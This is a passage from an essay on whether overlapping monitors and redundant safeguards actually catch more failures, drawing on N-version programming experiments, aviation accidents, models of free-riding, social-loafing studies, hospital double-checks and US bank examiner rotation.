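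They had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they assumed a distribution in which no input caused more than 10 percent of programs to fail. Individual programs failed on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the assumed variation in difficulty, reaching that rate took 17 programs.

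### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In 1984 Knight and Leveson ran a large test of the assumption of independence, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a version of the same program. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other and required each program to pass 200 tests before it could enter the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated cases and checked the answers against a reference program that had gone through several million tests.

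Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual failure rates, we would expect about 127 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed in every one of those cases, though we would expect less than one shared failure if the two were independent.

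Copying is unlikely to explain the shared mistakes, because they turned up at both universities, some 3,000 miles apart. A few students had misunderstood the same mathematics. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. In a questionnaire, the students gave similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

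Redundancy still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed about 700 times per million cases, while a vote among three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once per million cases, so a buyer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

The experiment annoyed some advocates of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. They said that the programs were small, the testing was inadequate and the development process was too casual to count as the real technique. They pointed out that a UCLA experiment with six programs had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

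In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that UCLA had not tested for independence and could not have done so by counting identical faults, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They also argued that UCLA's programs had less room to differ than those in their own experiment, because UCLA's 64-page specification dictated so many details. The reply is partisan, but it cites a NASA experiment that is harder to dismiss. A team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

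This doesn't establish how large the problem is elsewhere. Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other programs, and they never claimed that N-version programming was useless. One of the critics later co-wrote *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk), which studied a newer set of programs and still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic". Interest in the technique has revived now that language models can write many versions cheaply, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026), although AI models may share errors too.

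The experiment gives agencies a reason not to rely on separation alone. Keeping two teams of analysts apart stops them from copying each other's conclusions, but it doesn't make a difficult problem easier. If a danger grows so slowly that no single month's figures look alarming, both teams may well miss it independently.

### Same data, same funder, same training

Government monitors often share more than a difficult problem. Downer collects aviation and space accidents in which redundant parts failed together, and each accident has a fairly close counterpart in government.

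In June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. It could have flown on one, but all four were taking in the same air, and they restarted only after the plane had glided down out of the cloud. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. Monitors that depend on the same data can also fail together. If three regulators all watch a bank through the accounts it files, one convincing false entry can deceive all three, however good their analysts are.

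In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and shrapnel cut all three of the hydraulic systems the pilots needed to steer. Each system had its own pumps and fluid, but all three were close enough to the engine to be damaged by the same explosion. In government, a shared funder can weaken otherwise separate monitors at the same time. An inspectorate and a statistical office may use entirely different methods and still lose their best people in the same budget cut.

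The remedies for these two accidents differ. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) separates failures that one part induces in another, as on the DC-10, from failures with a common external cause, such as the ash. Shielding and distance can stop shrapnel, but they wouldn't have kept ash out of the 747's engines. Similarly, separate budgets protect monitors from a single cut, but they don't help if every monitor reads the same false accounts.

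The European rocket Ariane 5 failed on its first flight, in June 1996, because its guidance computer and the backup had the same design. The computer produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down, and the backup shut down within milliseconds for the same reason. The nearest equivalent among agencies is shared training. Two inspectorates that hire from the same courses and follow the same manual will probably dismiss the same warning signs as normal, so having the second review a case is much like having the first review it again.

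Shared maintenance can also cause otherwise separate parts to fail together. On one Lockheed L-1011, the same mechanics serviced all three engines and left the same oil seals off each one. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft across wide oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. Governments could adopt a similar rule fairly cheaply by not letting one contractor run the databases or train the staff of every agency that watches the same risk.

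### When one body merges the reports

Von Neumann's machine could be no more reliable than its last voter, and redundant signals in an aircraft likewise depend on whoever compares them. In January 1989, one engine of a British Midland 737 failed, the crew shut down the working one by mistake, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England. Downer notes that the pilot had disregarded the vibration gauges, which could have revealed the mistake, because such gauges were known to be unreliable.

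Adding a second comparing part doesn't solve the problem, because something would then have to compare the two. Downer quotes a 1993 report to the US aviation regulator, which acknowledged that some comparing parts are single points of failure and "just have to work correctly". Designers hope to keep them simpler than the parts being compared, but the comparing parts often become complicated too. When a pilot does the comparing, the aircraft's reliability calculation usually leaves the pilot out, because regulators assess the crew separately.

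A ministry or coordinating office that collects reports from several monitors and issues one conclusion can also block true alarms. Suppose it passes on a true alarm with probability 0.8. Two independent monitors that each catch 80 percent of failures will together catch 96 percent, but only 0.8 × 0.96, or about 77 percent, will reach the public, which is fewer than if a single monitor published its own findings. Adding monitors can't raise the figure above 80 percent, because every report goes through the same office. The arbitrators in the London mammography study had this power when they overruled alarms that only the software had raised.

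A coordinating office is still useful for filtering out false alarms and combining weak signals. But if it is the only route to the public, it could withhold a finding by mistake. Letting each monitor publish its own report prevents this, and the office can still add its judgment.

### What makes monitors different

Engineers sometimes hope that isolated teams will naturally produce different designs. Downer doubts this when the teams come from similar professional cultures and receive the same description of the problem. A manager can instead force the teams to differ by requiring, say, different programming languages. Both approaches can fail if all the designers have the same idea of normal conditions. If every engine on a plane is built to survive a 4-pound bird, a 20-pound swan threatens all of them, even if their designs differ.

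Giving monitors different inputs usually works better. Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and GPS, so a fault in one kind of signal need not affect the others. The birth records that showed the 2020 census had missed children were useful for the same reason. At a bank, one monitor might read the accounts, another might interview employees, and a third might follow payments through other banks' records.

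Monitors with different methods can do even better than independent ones, which is the mathematical case for preferring overlap to duplication. Eckhardt and Lee's formula covers monitors from a single population, which all find the same failures hard. In the example with 80 easy and 20 hard failures, two such monitors both missed 8 in 100. Suppose the second monitor uses a different method, so that it still misses 20 in total but has trouble with a different 20 failures. Each monitor then misses 60 percent of its own hard failures and 10 percent of the rest. On average, they both miss only 3 in 100, compared with 4 for independent monitors.

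Efforts to improve the monitors can make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more similar. The same could happen to agencies if they all adopted one checklist after a scandal. Each would get better at finding the known problem, but the problems they still missed might increasingly be the same ones.

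It is hard to know in advance whether two monitors are different enough. Suppose records cover 100 past failures, and each monitor missed 20 of them. If the monitors were independent, both would have missed about 4 of the same failures. If their misses had a correlation of 0.3, both would have missed about 9. Chance can easily shift either number by 2 or 3, so a result of 6 would fit both cases. There are rarely enough serious failures for even this weak test, and those that both monitors missed may never have entered the records.

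As common-cause events become rarer, the remaining risk becomes harder to estimate. Ma and colleagues report 164 such events at American nuclear plants between 1997 and 2001, but only 13 between 2017 and 2020. Aviation regulators get around this shortage of data partly by requiring new aircraft to resemble older ones with long safety records. Downer thinks they rely on those records much more than on calculations about redundancy, but a newly created pair of agencies has no such record.

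A government could plant known failures, such as false entries in a set of test accounts, and see which monitors report them. This would show whether the monitors miss the same things without waiting for a real disaster. But the people designing the test can only plant failures they have thought of, and before 1982 nobody in the aviation industry had considered the danger of volcanic ash.

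## Do monitors work less hard when others are watching?

The calculations so far have assumed that a monitor's miss rate stays the same when another monitor is added. That is reasonable for a hydraulic pump, which has no awareness of the other pumps on the aircraft, but an agency that knows another agency covers the same ground may decide to spend its staff time on something else. This is called free-riding, and it can affect even monitors that are able to see the failure.

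### The same effort spread over more monitors

In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) modeled a team that guards a system against errors. Each of n monitors watches independently and chooses its own miss rate, e. Achieving a miss rate of e takes effort c(e), which is zero for a monitor that misses everything (e = 1) and rises ever more steeply as e approaches zero. If an error occurs and every monitor misses it, each incurs a penalty B.

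To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that an error is certain to occur. Each monitor then tries to minimize the chance that all of them miss it, multiplied by B, plus its own cost of effort. It stops trying harder when a little more effort would cost as much as it saves in expected penalties. If all the monitors behave alike, this happens when

eⁿ⁻¹B = −c′(e)

The left side is the benefit of lowering e slightly, and the right side is the cost. The benefit contains eⁿ⁻¹ because a monitor's effort matters only if all the others miss the error. Each added monitor makes that less likely, so every monitor tries less hard. Cheng shows that the individual miss rate always rises with n.

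Whether adding monitors makes the whole team better depends on the shape of the cost function. Suppose c(e) = −k ln e, where k sets the scale of the costs, and k/B = 0.01. The condition then becomes eⁿ = k/B. Since eⁿ is the chance that everyone misses the error, the team misses 1 percent of errors whatever its size. One monitor working alone misses 1 percent, two miss 10 percent each, and three miss about 22 percent each. The total effort doesn't change either, because two monitors each do half the work that one would do alone.

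Extra monitors do help if c(e) = k(1/e − 1). The condition is then eⁿ⁺¹ = k/B, and the team's miss rate falls from 10 percent with one monitor to 4.6 percent with two and 3.2 percent with three. If each monitor worked as hard as a lone one, the rate would fall to 1 percent with two and 0.1 percent with three.

Cheng's general condition is that adding monitors lowers the team's miss rate only if the elasticity of the marginal cost of monitoring is greater than 1. That is, when a monitor's miss rate rises by 1 percent, the cost of its next bit of effort must fall by more than 1 percent. The elasticity is 1 for the logarithmic cost and 2 for the reciprocal one. If it is below 1, adding monitors raises the team's miss rate, as in the last column of the table, where the elasticity is one half.

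| Monitors | Errors all miss, at constant effort | With c(e) = −k ln e | With c(e) = k(1/e − 1) | With c(e) = 2k(1 − √e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% | 4.6% | 0.22% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1% | 3.2% | 0.40% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 1% | 1.5% | 0.79% |

The square-root cost violates one of Cheng's assumptions because it makes the cost of a perfect record finite. Adding a tiny logarithmic cost fixes this and barely changes the figures.

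With all three cost functions, the miss rate approaches 1 percent as the team grows. In a very large team, each monitor does almost nothing, and the miss rate settles at the point where even the easiest bit of effort isn't worth making. A government can get below that level by raising the penalty or making the work easier, but not by adding more monitors. Raising the penalty can also be better than adding a monitor to a small team. With the reciprocal cost, doubling the penalty B for two monitors cuts their joint miss rate from 4.6 to 2.9 percent, slightly more than adding a third monitor would.

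These results depend heavily on the penalty being collective. If each monitor instead incurred the penalty B whenever it missed an error, even one a colleague caught, the factor eⁿ⁻¹ would disappear, each monitor would work as hard as it would alone, and the reciprocal example would return to 10, 1 and 0.1 percent. Nobody has measured c(e) for a real agency, so the model can't predict which column of the table would apply. It does show that multiplying the miss rates of monitors that have only worked alone can be badly misleading.

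### Agencies with their own policy aims

Cheng's monitors all want to avoid the error and dislike only the work. Agencies may also disagree with the politicians they answer to about what the work should achieve. Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models a political principal, such as a minister or a legislature, who decides how many agents should handle a task. The agents choose their own policies or levels of effort, and their policy preferences may be opposed to the principal's.

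Ting found that redundancy can help a principal whose aims differ from those of her agents. It helps less if even one agent wants roughly what she wants, presumably because that agent would do much of the work without a rival. Several agents can also do worse than one because of collective action problems. If two agencies both want safe dams, for example, each benefits when the other pays for the inspection, so each has a reason to wait. An agency that inspects dams mainly to protect fish has less reason to leave the job to engineers who don't care about fish. This is another possible advantage of overlap over duplication, though the two agencies may then look for different things.

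According to Ting, redundancy may also be unnecessary if the principal can take the task away from an agent. The threat of losing its jurisdiction could discipline a single agency. Such a threat is less promising for detection, because a minister can only punish a miss she knows about, and she may need a second monitor to find out.

The politicians who supervise an agency can free-ride too. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* models several legislative overseers who can each investigate the same agency. Whatever one learns leaks to the others, so for some levels of required effort they investigate less than would be in their joint interest. The ninety committees and subcommittees that once claimed jurisdiction over the Environmental Protection Agency may therefore have investigated less than one would expect from so many overseers. Similarly, publishing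 a report stops a coordinating office from burying it, but also lets every other monitor use the findings without doing the work, and some may then skip their own investigation.

### Could more guards make a site less secure?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could backfire, citing common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

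He used "common-mode error" to mean that an extra component can add a new way for the whole system to fail. Ghaffarzadegan explains this with aircraft engines in *How a System Backfires*. A plane with four engines is less likely than a plane with two to lose all its power, but more likely to have an engine fire that destroys it. At a nuclear site, the extra guard might be working for the terrorists. Most monitors can't do this kind of damage. A guard who opens the gate defeats all the other guards, but an inspector who overlooks a crack doesn't stop anyone else from seeing it unless his approval closes the case.

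Social shirking means that people make less effort because they expect others to take care of the problem. Pluralistic ignorance is a related effect that doesn't require laziness. Someone notices something odd but decides it must be fine because nobody else looks worried. Several agencies could reassure each other in this way, each treating the others' silence as evidence that nothing is wrong. The design researcher Donald Norman suspected shirking in the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which was apparently caused by switches that workers had installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, concluded that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to catch the mistake. One missed fault can't show that, since a smaller group might have missed it too.

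Overcompensation happens when people take more risks because they feel safer. Norman's example is drivers who go faster because they are wearing seat belts. A company might likewise run a plant closer to its limits because three agencies inspect it. The agencies would catch the same share of failures as before, but more failures would occur.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a curve in which a lone guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With six guards, no guard is effective at all. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, replied in the same issue of the journal. His paper, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), kept Sagan's starting point but assumed that each additional guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table gives the chance that at least one guard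 does the job under each assumption.

| Guards | No shirking | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 0% | 85% | 99.8% |

Multiplying by 0.85 removes the sudden collapse, but the force still slowly becomes less effective after the fifth guard, and 14 guards are slightly less effective than one. Multiplying by 0.95 makes shirking almost irrelevant. Even in Sagan's version, a second guard is worth having. The disagreement therefore matters more to a government that already has several monitors and wants another than to one choosing between one monitor and two.

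Bunn thought the multiplying version more plausible because so many facilities employ large guard forces, which suggests that experienced people don't expect effectiveness to fall to zero. This is not a strong argument, since Sagan's complaint was that officials add guards without thinking about it. More importantly, Bunn pointed out that nobody had public data on the shape of the curve, which may differ between facilities and countries.

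Bunn also noted ways extra guards might make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said in interviews that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stand and fight. It could also put two people on every critical task, so that no traitor was ever alone, and one traitor among 20 guards would matter less than one among five. But he added problems that Sagan had not mentioned. Plants that need more guards quickly may make the existing ones work longer hours, cut training and background checks, or hold down pay. There was some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that all of this had happened at some American plants after 2001. The same could happen to monitors if a government created a second agency by splitting the budget of the first.

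Ghaffarzadegan simulated a force that keeps hiring until people feel secure. Guards start to shirk once there are more of them than the site needs, but their effectiveness never falls below 55 percent. With these numbers, 12 guards provide less security than 10, and it takes about 17 to do the work of 10 attentive ones. Because hiring continues, the site eventually reaches the desired level of security, so shirking on its own wastes money without making the site less secure. But infiltration reduced security because the force grew faster than managers' ability to supervise it, and shirking made this worse by increasing the demand for new guards. When supervision grew along with the force, security reached the desired level.

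Overcompensation had a more surprising, indirect effect on security. The simulated managers kept opening risky facilities until they had used up the safety margin. In the version published in 2008, Ghaffarzadegan stressed that this happened however weak the terrorists were at the start. The simulation is useful for working out what Sagan's objections imply in combination, but it can't show how strong they are, because Ghaffarzadegan chose the numbers.

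Yellman argued that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy, citing the service records of jet engines in large airliners. Those records are good evidence about related mechanical failures but little evidence about shirking, because engines, unlike people, can't choose to do less when they have backup. Ghaffarzadegan also reports that George Apostolakis doubted extra guards are redundant at all, since one guard often can't do the whole job. That objection has less force for monitors because it concerns capacity, such as the strength guards add to each other in a gunfight.

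### Two people watching one machine

Psychologists have tested shirking directly, under the name of social loafing. Much of the work on safety checks comes from Dietlind Cymek and others at the Technical University of Berlin. For *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey put 36 people in a simulated chemical plant control room. Each person had to order chemicals, exchange coolant, and check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data. Some did everything alone, while others were told that a partner was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's combined performance would count.

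People working alone fully checked about 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while those with a partner checked about 85. Together, two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person covered alone. If the partners had worked independently and as hard as the solo participants, each pair would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore seems to have eliminated about half of the expected gain, and the sample was too small to show whether the remaining gain was real.

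The automation never failed in that experiment, so it measured checking, not detection. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, also counted the failures people found. Participants with a partner found 25 percent fewer than participants working alone, and the two partners combined did no better than one person working alone. If the partners' misses had been independent, the pair should still have beaten a solo participant despite the 25 percent drop, unless solo participants were already catching nearly 90 percent of failures. The partners may have tended to miss the same failures, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest gain.

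The loafing largely disappeared when participants expected feedback on their individual performance. They checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pairs found more failures than a single person did. In an earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, only the people who expected no individual feedback checked less. Cheng's model would lead us to expect this when each monitor is held responsible for its own misses.

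Inspectors do not always loaf when someone else checks the same material, even without feedback. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to search blurry images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E among Fs. In one experiment, two inspectors examined the same images in turn without seeing each other's marks, and they searched as carefully as people working alone. A solo inspector found 40 percent of the targets and a pair found 71 percent, slightly more than the 65 percent expected from two independent inspectors.

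In another experiment, the later inspector saw marks supposedly made by the earlier one. Cymek had scripted the marks to be correct for most of the session and then stop, leaving nine targets unmarked. Later inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for earlier inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between later and earlier inspectors was statistically significant. The earlier inspectors may have widened that gap by taking extra care, knowing that someone would see their work. In the stretch without marks, the pairs still found 67 percent of the targets, while solo inspectors found 36 percent.

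Loafing was stronger in a similar 2022 study that Cymek describes, in which participants had other tasks to do at the same time. Participants who saw the results of a highly reliable partner checked much less, but they didn't spend the time they saved on the tasks that were theirs alone. When they couldn't see the partner's results, they didn't loaf. Other researchers found that people checking a document spent less time on it and missed more errors if a very reliable person had already checked it, but not if the earlier reader was less reliable. So it seems to matter a lot whether monitors can see that somebody competent has already done the work. Most centers in the English breast screening program let the second reader see the first reader's decision, so the conditions for this kind of loafing exist there, but the screening records can't show whether it occurs.

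People may also work less hard when their partner is a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects on images of circuit boards. About half believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards before them. The robot's inspection was staged so that it marked every defect until the last quarter of the session, when it missed five. Students working with the robot found 3.3 of these on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. The difference is significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, and it rests on just five defects.

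Both groups searched about the same area of each board and took about the same time, so the students with the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them. If the same thing happens in an inspectorate, inspectors would make as many visits and spend as many hours on them but detect less, and a legislature that judged the inspectorate by visits and hours would see nothing wrong.

### Double-checking in hospitals

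Hospitals commonly require two nurses to check certain high-risk drugs before giving them to a patient. Because the nurses are professionals whose mistakes can kill people, this is a more realistic test than an hour in a laboratory. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of whether nurses follow the rule and how to get more of them to do so. In the observational studies it cites, nurses carried out the required checks for between about half and almost all doses. They skipped checks when they were busy, no second nurse was free, or they thought the risk was low.

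A recorded check may also be done poorly. Nurses sometimes treat the check as routine, rely on each other to be careful, or hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. The record shows only that two people signed, so an auditor who counted signatures would conclude that the safeguard was working.

There is little good evidence that double-checking prevents errors. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2020 review that found only three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses complied. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes a systematic review that reached the same conclusion, and adds that most of the comparative studies did not establish whether the two checks were independent.

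An older hospital study found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single checking, according to *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. If everything else was equal, the second nurse caught about 29 percent of the errors that the first would have let through, or about one for every 1,160 medications. The researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. Loafing could explain the result, but so could rushed checks or drug names that both nurses find confusing. Researchers can't separate these explanations with studies of this kind, which measure errors but not effort.

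### From students to agencies

The people in the Berlin experiments had little to lose. They were mostly students, usually working with a stranger for an hour or two, and in most of the conditions that produced loafing they expected to be judged only as a pair. Agencies have more at stake because they have public reputations, budgets and critics. If a bridge collapses a month after two agencies inspected it, journalists will ask each agency what its inspectors wrote. This scrutiny resembles the individual feedback that removed loafing in the 2018 experiments, so the laboratory results may overstate the problem for agencies that care about their reputations.

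But people may also loaf less in a laboratory than in ordinary work. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch point out that participants assume someone is observing them, and suggest that field studies might find larger effects. Bunn expected a similar distortion in security exercises with mock attackers, because the guards know when the test is taking place and are unlikely to shirk during it.

Agencies, like the participants in the chemical plant, also have many competing duties, and the same staff must cover them all. When money is short, the safest work to cut is work that another agency also does, because nobody else will cover the duties that belong to one agency alone. Even a diligent manager might make such cuts. Cheng's model may describe this budget decision better than it describes a student's wandering attention, since the manager can compare an inspection's cost with the chance that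 it will make a difference.

Concern for reputation deters slacking only if misses come to light soon enough and someone can tell which agency was responsible. A bridge collapse meets both conditions. Agencies that watch for a slow decline may go years without learning whether they missed it, and an official who expects to retire before a failure becomes obvious has little to fear from it.

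## What have real agencies with overlapping duties caught or missed?

Researchers can't run laboratory experiments on whole agencies, so they have to study arrangements that governments set up for their own reasons. In 1980 the political scientist Jonathan Bendor did this with public transit in three American metropolitan areas.

### Buses and trains in three cities

In a volume of *Redundancy in Public Transit*, Bendor tested whether overlapping services keep running through more kinds of trouble than a single service would, and whether rival planners search harder for alternatives, as Landau's argument predicts. He studied services in the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington, D.C., and planning in Minneapolis-St. Paul.

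In the Bay Area, one agency ran buses and another ran rapid rail, with overlapping services. The bus agency had two long strikes, and the rail agency had mechanical trouble and labor disputes. Because the two were almost completely independent, trouble at one did not disrupt the other, and together they were more reliable than either alone.

That is good evidence that separate agencies can fail independently, at least when the failures come from their own staff and machines. But we would expect two services together to be more reliable than either alone, because a passenger who can choose between them will nearly always do at least as well as one who has only the better service. It is harder to show that two operators are more reliable than one good one, and the evidence from Washington counts against Bendor on that question.

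In Washington, a single agency ran both the buses and the trains. The transit system was more reliable than Bendor had expected, largely because its technical design was conservative. A government can evidently get some of the benefit of a backup by building one system carefully.

The single agency's top managers also apparently saw their mission as completing the rail system, and for several years they gave the old, ailing bus system too little support and attention. Bendor found no clear evidence that the merger itself had saved money. Cutting bus routes that ran parallel to the rail lines did save several million dollars a year, but it also removed the service passengers would have used if the trains had stopped.

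With only one city of each kind, Bendor couldn't separate the effect of the organization from the effect of the equipment. The Bay Area got a harder test in 1989, when the Loma Prieta earthquake put the Bay Bridge out of use. ACCESS Magazine's *Redundancy* describes how drivers switched to other bridges and many commuters took BART, the rapid rail system, through its tube under the bay. The tube had room for them because of a huge amount of unused capacity, which might have looked like waste before the earthquake. The earthquake could also have closed both the bridge and the tube, in which case having both would not have helped.

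The Minneapolis-St. Paul case comes closest to detection. Two regional agencies promoted different transit designs, and their rivalry drew public attention to the basic choices and gave the state legislature time to think about them. It also made it harder for planners to choose an answer in advance, and no participant had envisaged the final design. This is the kind of comparison Landau wanted. But the dispute became too personal, and Bendor suggested formal rules of due process for such contests. Personal hostility could also weaken a real warning, because legislators who think they are watching a feud may stop listening to either side.

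Bendor measured service and planning, which differ from detecting hidden failures. A bus strike or the faulty rudder on Landau's airliner is soon obvious to the people it affects, but a danger that an inspectorate has overlooked is not.

### Coordination without a common boss

In *Coordination Without Hierarchy*, Chisholm (1992) argued that critics of the Bay Area's transit system were making "a great leap" when they concluded that its agencies were uncoordinated. The critics had shown only that the agencies depended on one another and had no common superior. Some thirty-five organizations offered transit services in the area, not counting taxis and other small operators. The critics thought this arrangement was chaotic, and a state senator was drafting a bill to merge seventeen transit systems into three or four.

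Chisholm, who had helped write the larger transit study that included Bendor's volume, observed officials at work in the Bay Area and Washington. He concluded that informal arrangements could coordinate separate organizations effectively. People who have to deal with each other repeatedly develop strong norms of behavior, even without a shared boss. He also argued that mergers could not remove real conflicts of interest, and that some past reorganizations had done considerable damage for little benefit.

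If Chisholm is right, agencies can compare their findings without merging, which partly answers GAO's complaint about poor coordination. But this may work better for transit operators than for monitoring agencies, because transit operators share passengers every day and have a constant reason to call each other. The Coast Guard and the Consumer Product Safety Commission were rarely in touch about the boating equipment that GAO reviewed.

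Frequent contact may also lead monitors to reassure each other that nothing is wrong, a risk that bus operators don't face. Chisholm said he owed his deepest intellectual debt to Landau, so he was not a neutral judge of these questions, but he based his argument on close observation of working agencies.

### Two examiners for the same bank

Bank supervision is a better comparison, because American law has made two supervisors take turns examining the same banks. A state-chartered bank answers to both its state's banking department and a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Examiners visit the bank, review its loans, meet its managers, and rate it from 1 (fewest concerns) to 5 (most).

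Simply comparing banks that have different supervisors would be misleading, because banks choose their charters and a weak bank may pick the supervisor it expects to be lenient. If the banks under one supervisor failed more often, nobody could tell whether lax supervision had caused the failures or attracted banks that were going to fail anyway.

A 1994 law, the Riegle Act, led by accident to a way of comparing state and federal bank examiners. To spare state-chartered banks two examinations in the same year, regulators arranged for state and federal examiners to alternate, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. Who comes next therefore depends on the schedule, not the bank's condition. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners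 had no reason to arrive more often in bad years, so if they gave worse ratings over many turns, the difference must have come from the examiners or from how the banks responded to them.

Federal examiners were clearly tougher. The table shows who made the changes when a bank's rating changed.

| Change in rating | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades, banks shared with the Federal Reserve | 73% | 27% |
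| Downgrades, banks shared with the FDIC | 60% | 40% |
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| All downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The gap was widest in the ratings for management, where examiners have the most room for judgment. Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits under federal supervision, and some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. The prospect of a tougher examiner may therefore have made banks more honest about loans they already knew were bad.

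Agarwal and colleagues interpreted the upgrades as state examiners undoing some of the federal examiners' work. That may be partly unfair to the states, because a state examination normally follows a federal one. If a bank fixes a problem the federal examiner found, the state examiner is the first who can give it credit.

### Were the tougher examiners right?

An examiner who gives more bad ratings may be catching more weak banks or just raising more false alarms, and what later happens to the banks gives some indication of which. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how much worse each bank's federal ratings had been than its state ratings. When this gap was one standard deviation larger, the bank was about 40 percent more likely to become a "problem bank" later. The result held after they controlled for the bank's average past rating and for how much the two examiners disagreed in either direction.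 Federal ratings that were harsher than the state's therefore predicted trouble on average, and did not merely reflect that a bank was complicated to examine.

However, regulators define a problem bank as one rated 4 or 5, so the examiners who gave the early warnings also helped decide which warnings had come true. If federal examiners were too harsh, some of their later ratings would have seemed to confirm their earlier ones.

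Bank failures are firmer evidence because they are not just a difference of opinion between examiners. States where local examiners were more lenient than federal ones had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the bailout money from the 2008 financial crisis. The FDIC also sold troubled banks' assets at larger discounts in those states. But these comparisons are between whole states, and a deep local recession could both make examiners more lenient and make banks more likely to fail.

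State examiners were more lenient when the local economy was weak. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was about 50 percent larger. State examiners probably worried about jobs and lending in their own state, so they were most lenient when banks were most likely to be in trouble. The gap was smaller in states that spent more of their budget on training and had more experienced examiners. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of getting jobs in the industry.

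Agarwal and colleagues doubted that the rotation was a way to save money by alternating quick checks with thorough ones. A sensible version of that system would use the thorough check when banks were in the worst shape, but the rotation stayed on schedule even as the states became more lenient. They also found no difference in loan growth between periods of federal and state supervision. Federal strictness apparently didn't make banks lend less, at least in the short run, so any false alarms may have done relatively little harm.

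The start of the rotation is even more relevant to redundancy, because both supervisors oversaw these banks in every cycle before it and only one examined them at a time afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues compared the banks with similar national banks and savings institutions whose supervision had not changed in this way. Over the next eight quarters, the state-chartered banks received better ratings than the comparison group, reported fewer bad loans, and held slightly less equity relative to their assets.

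Those results are consistent with weaker supervision, although banks that had become healthier would also have better ratings and fewer bad loans. It is also hard to judge the value of a second monitor from them, because the change removed the tougher examiner from every other cycle, so banks lost both a second opinion and the stricter one. Removing the state examiner instead, and keeping the federal one every time, might have made little difference.

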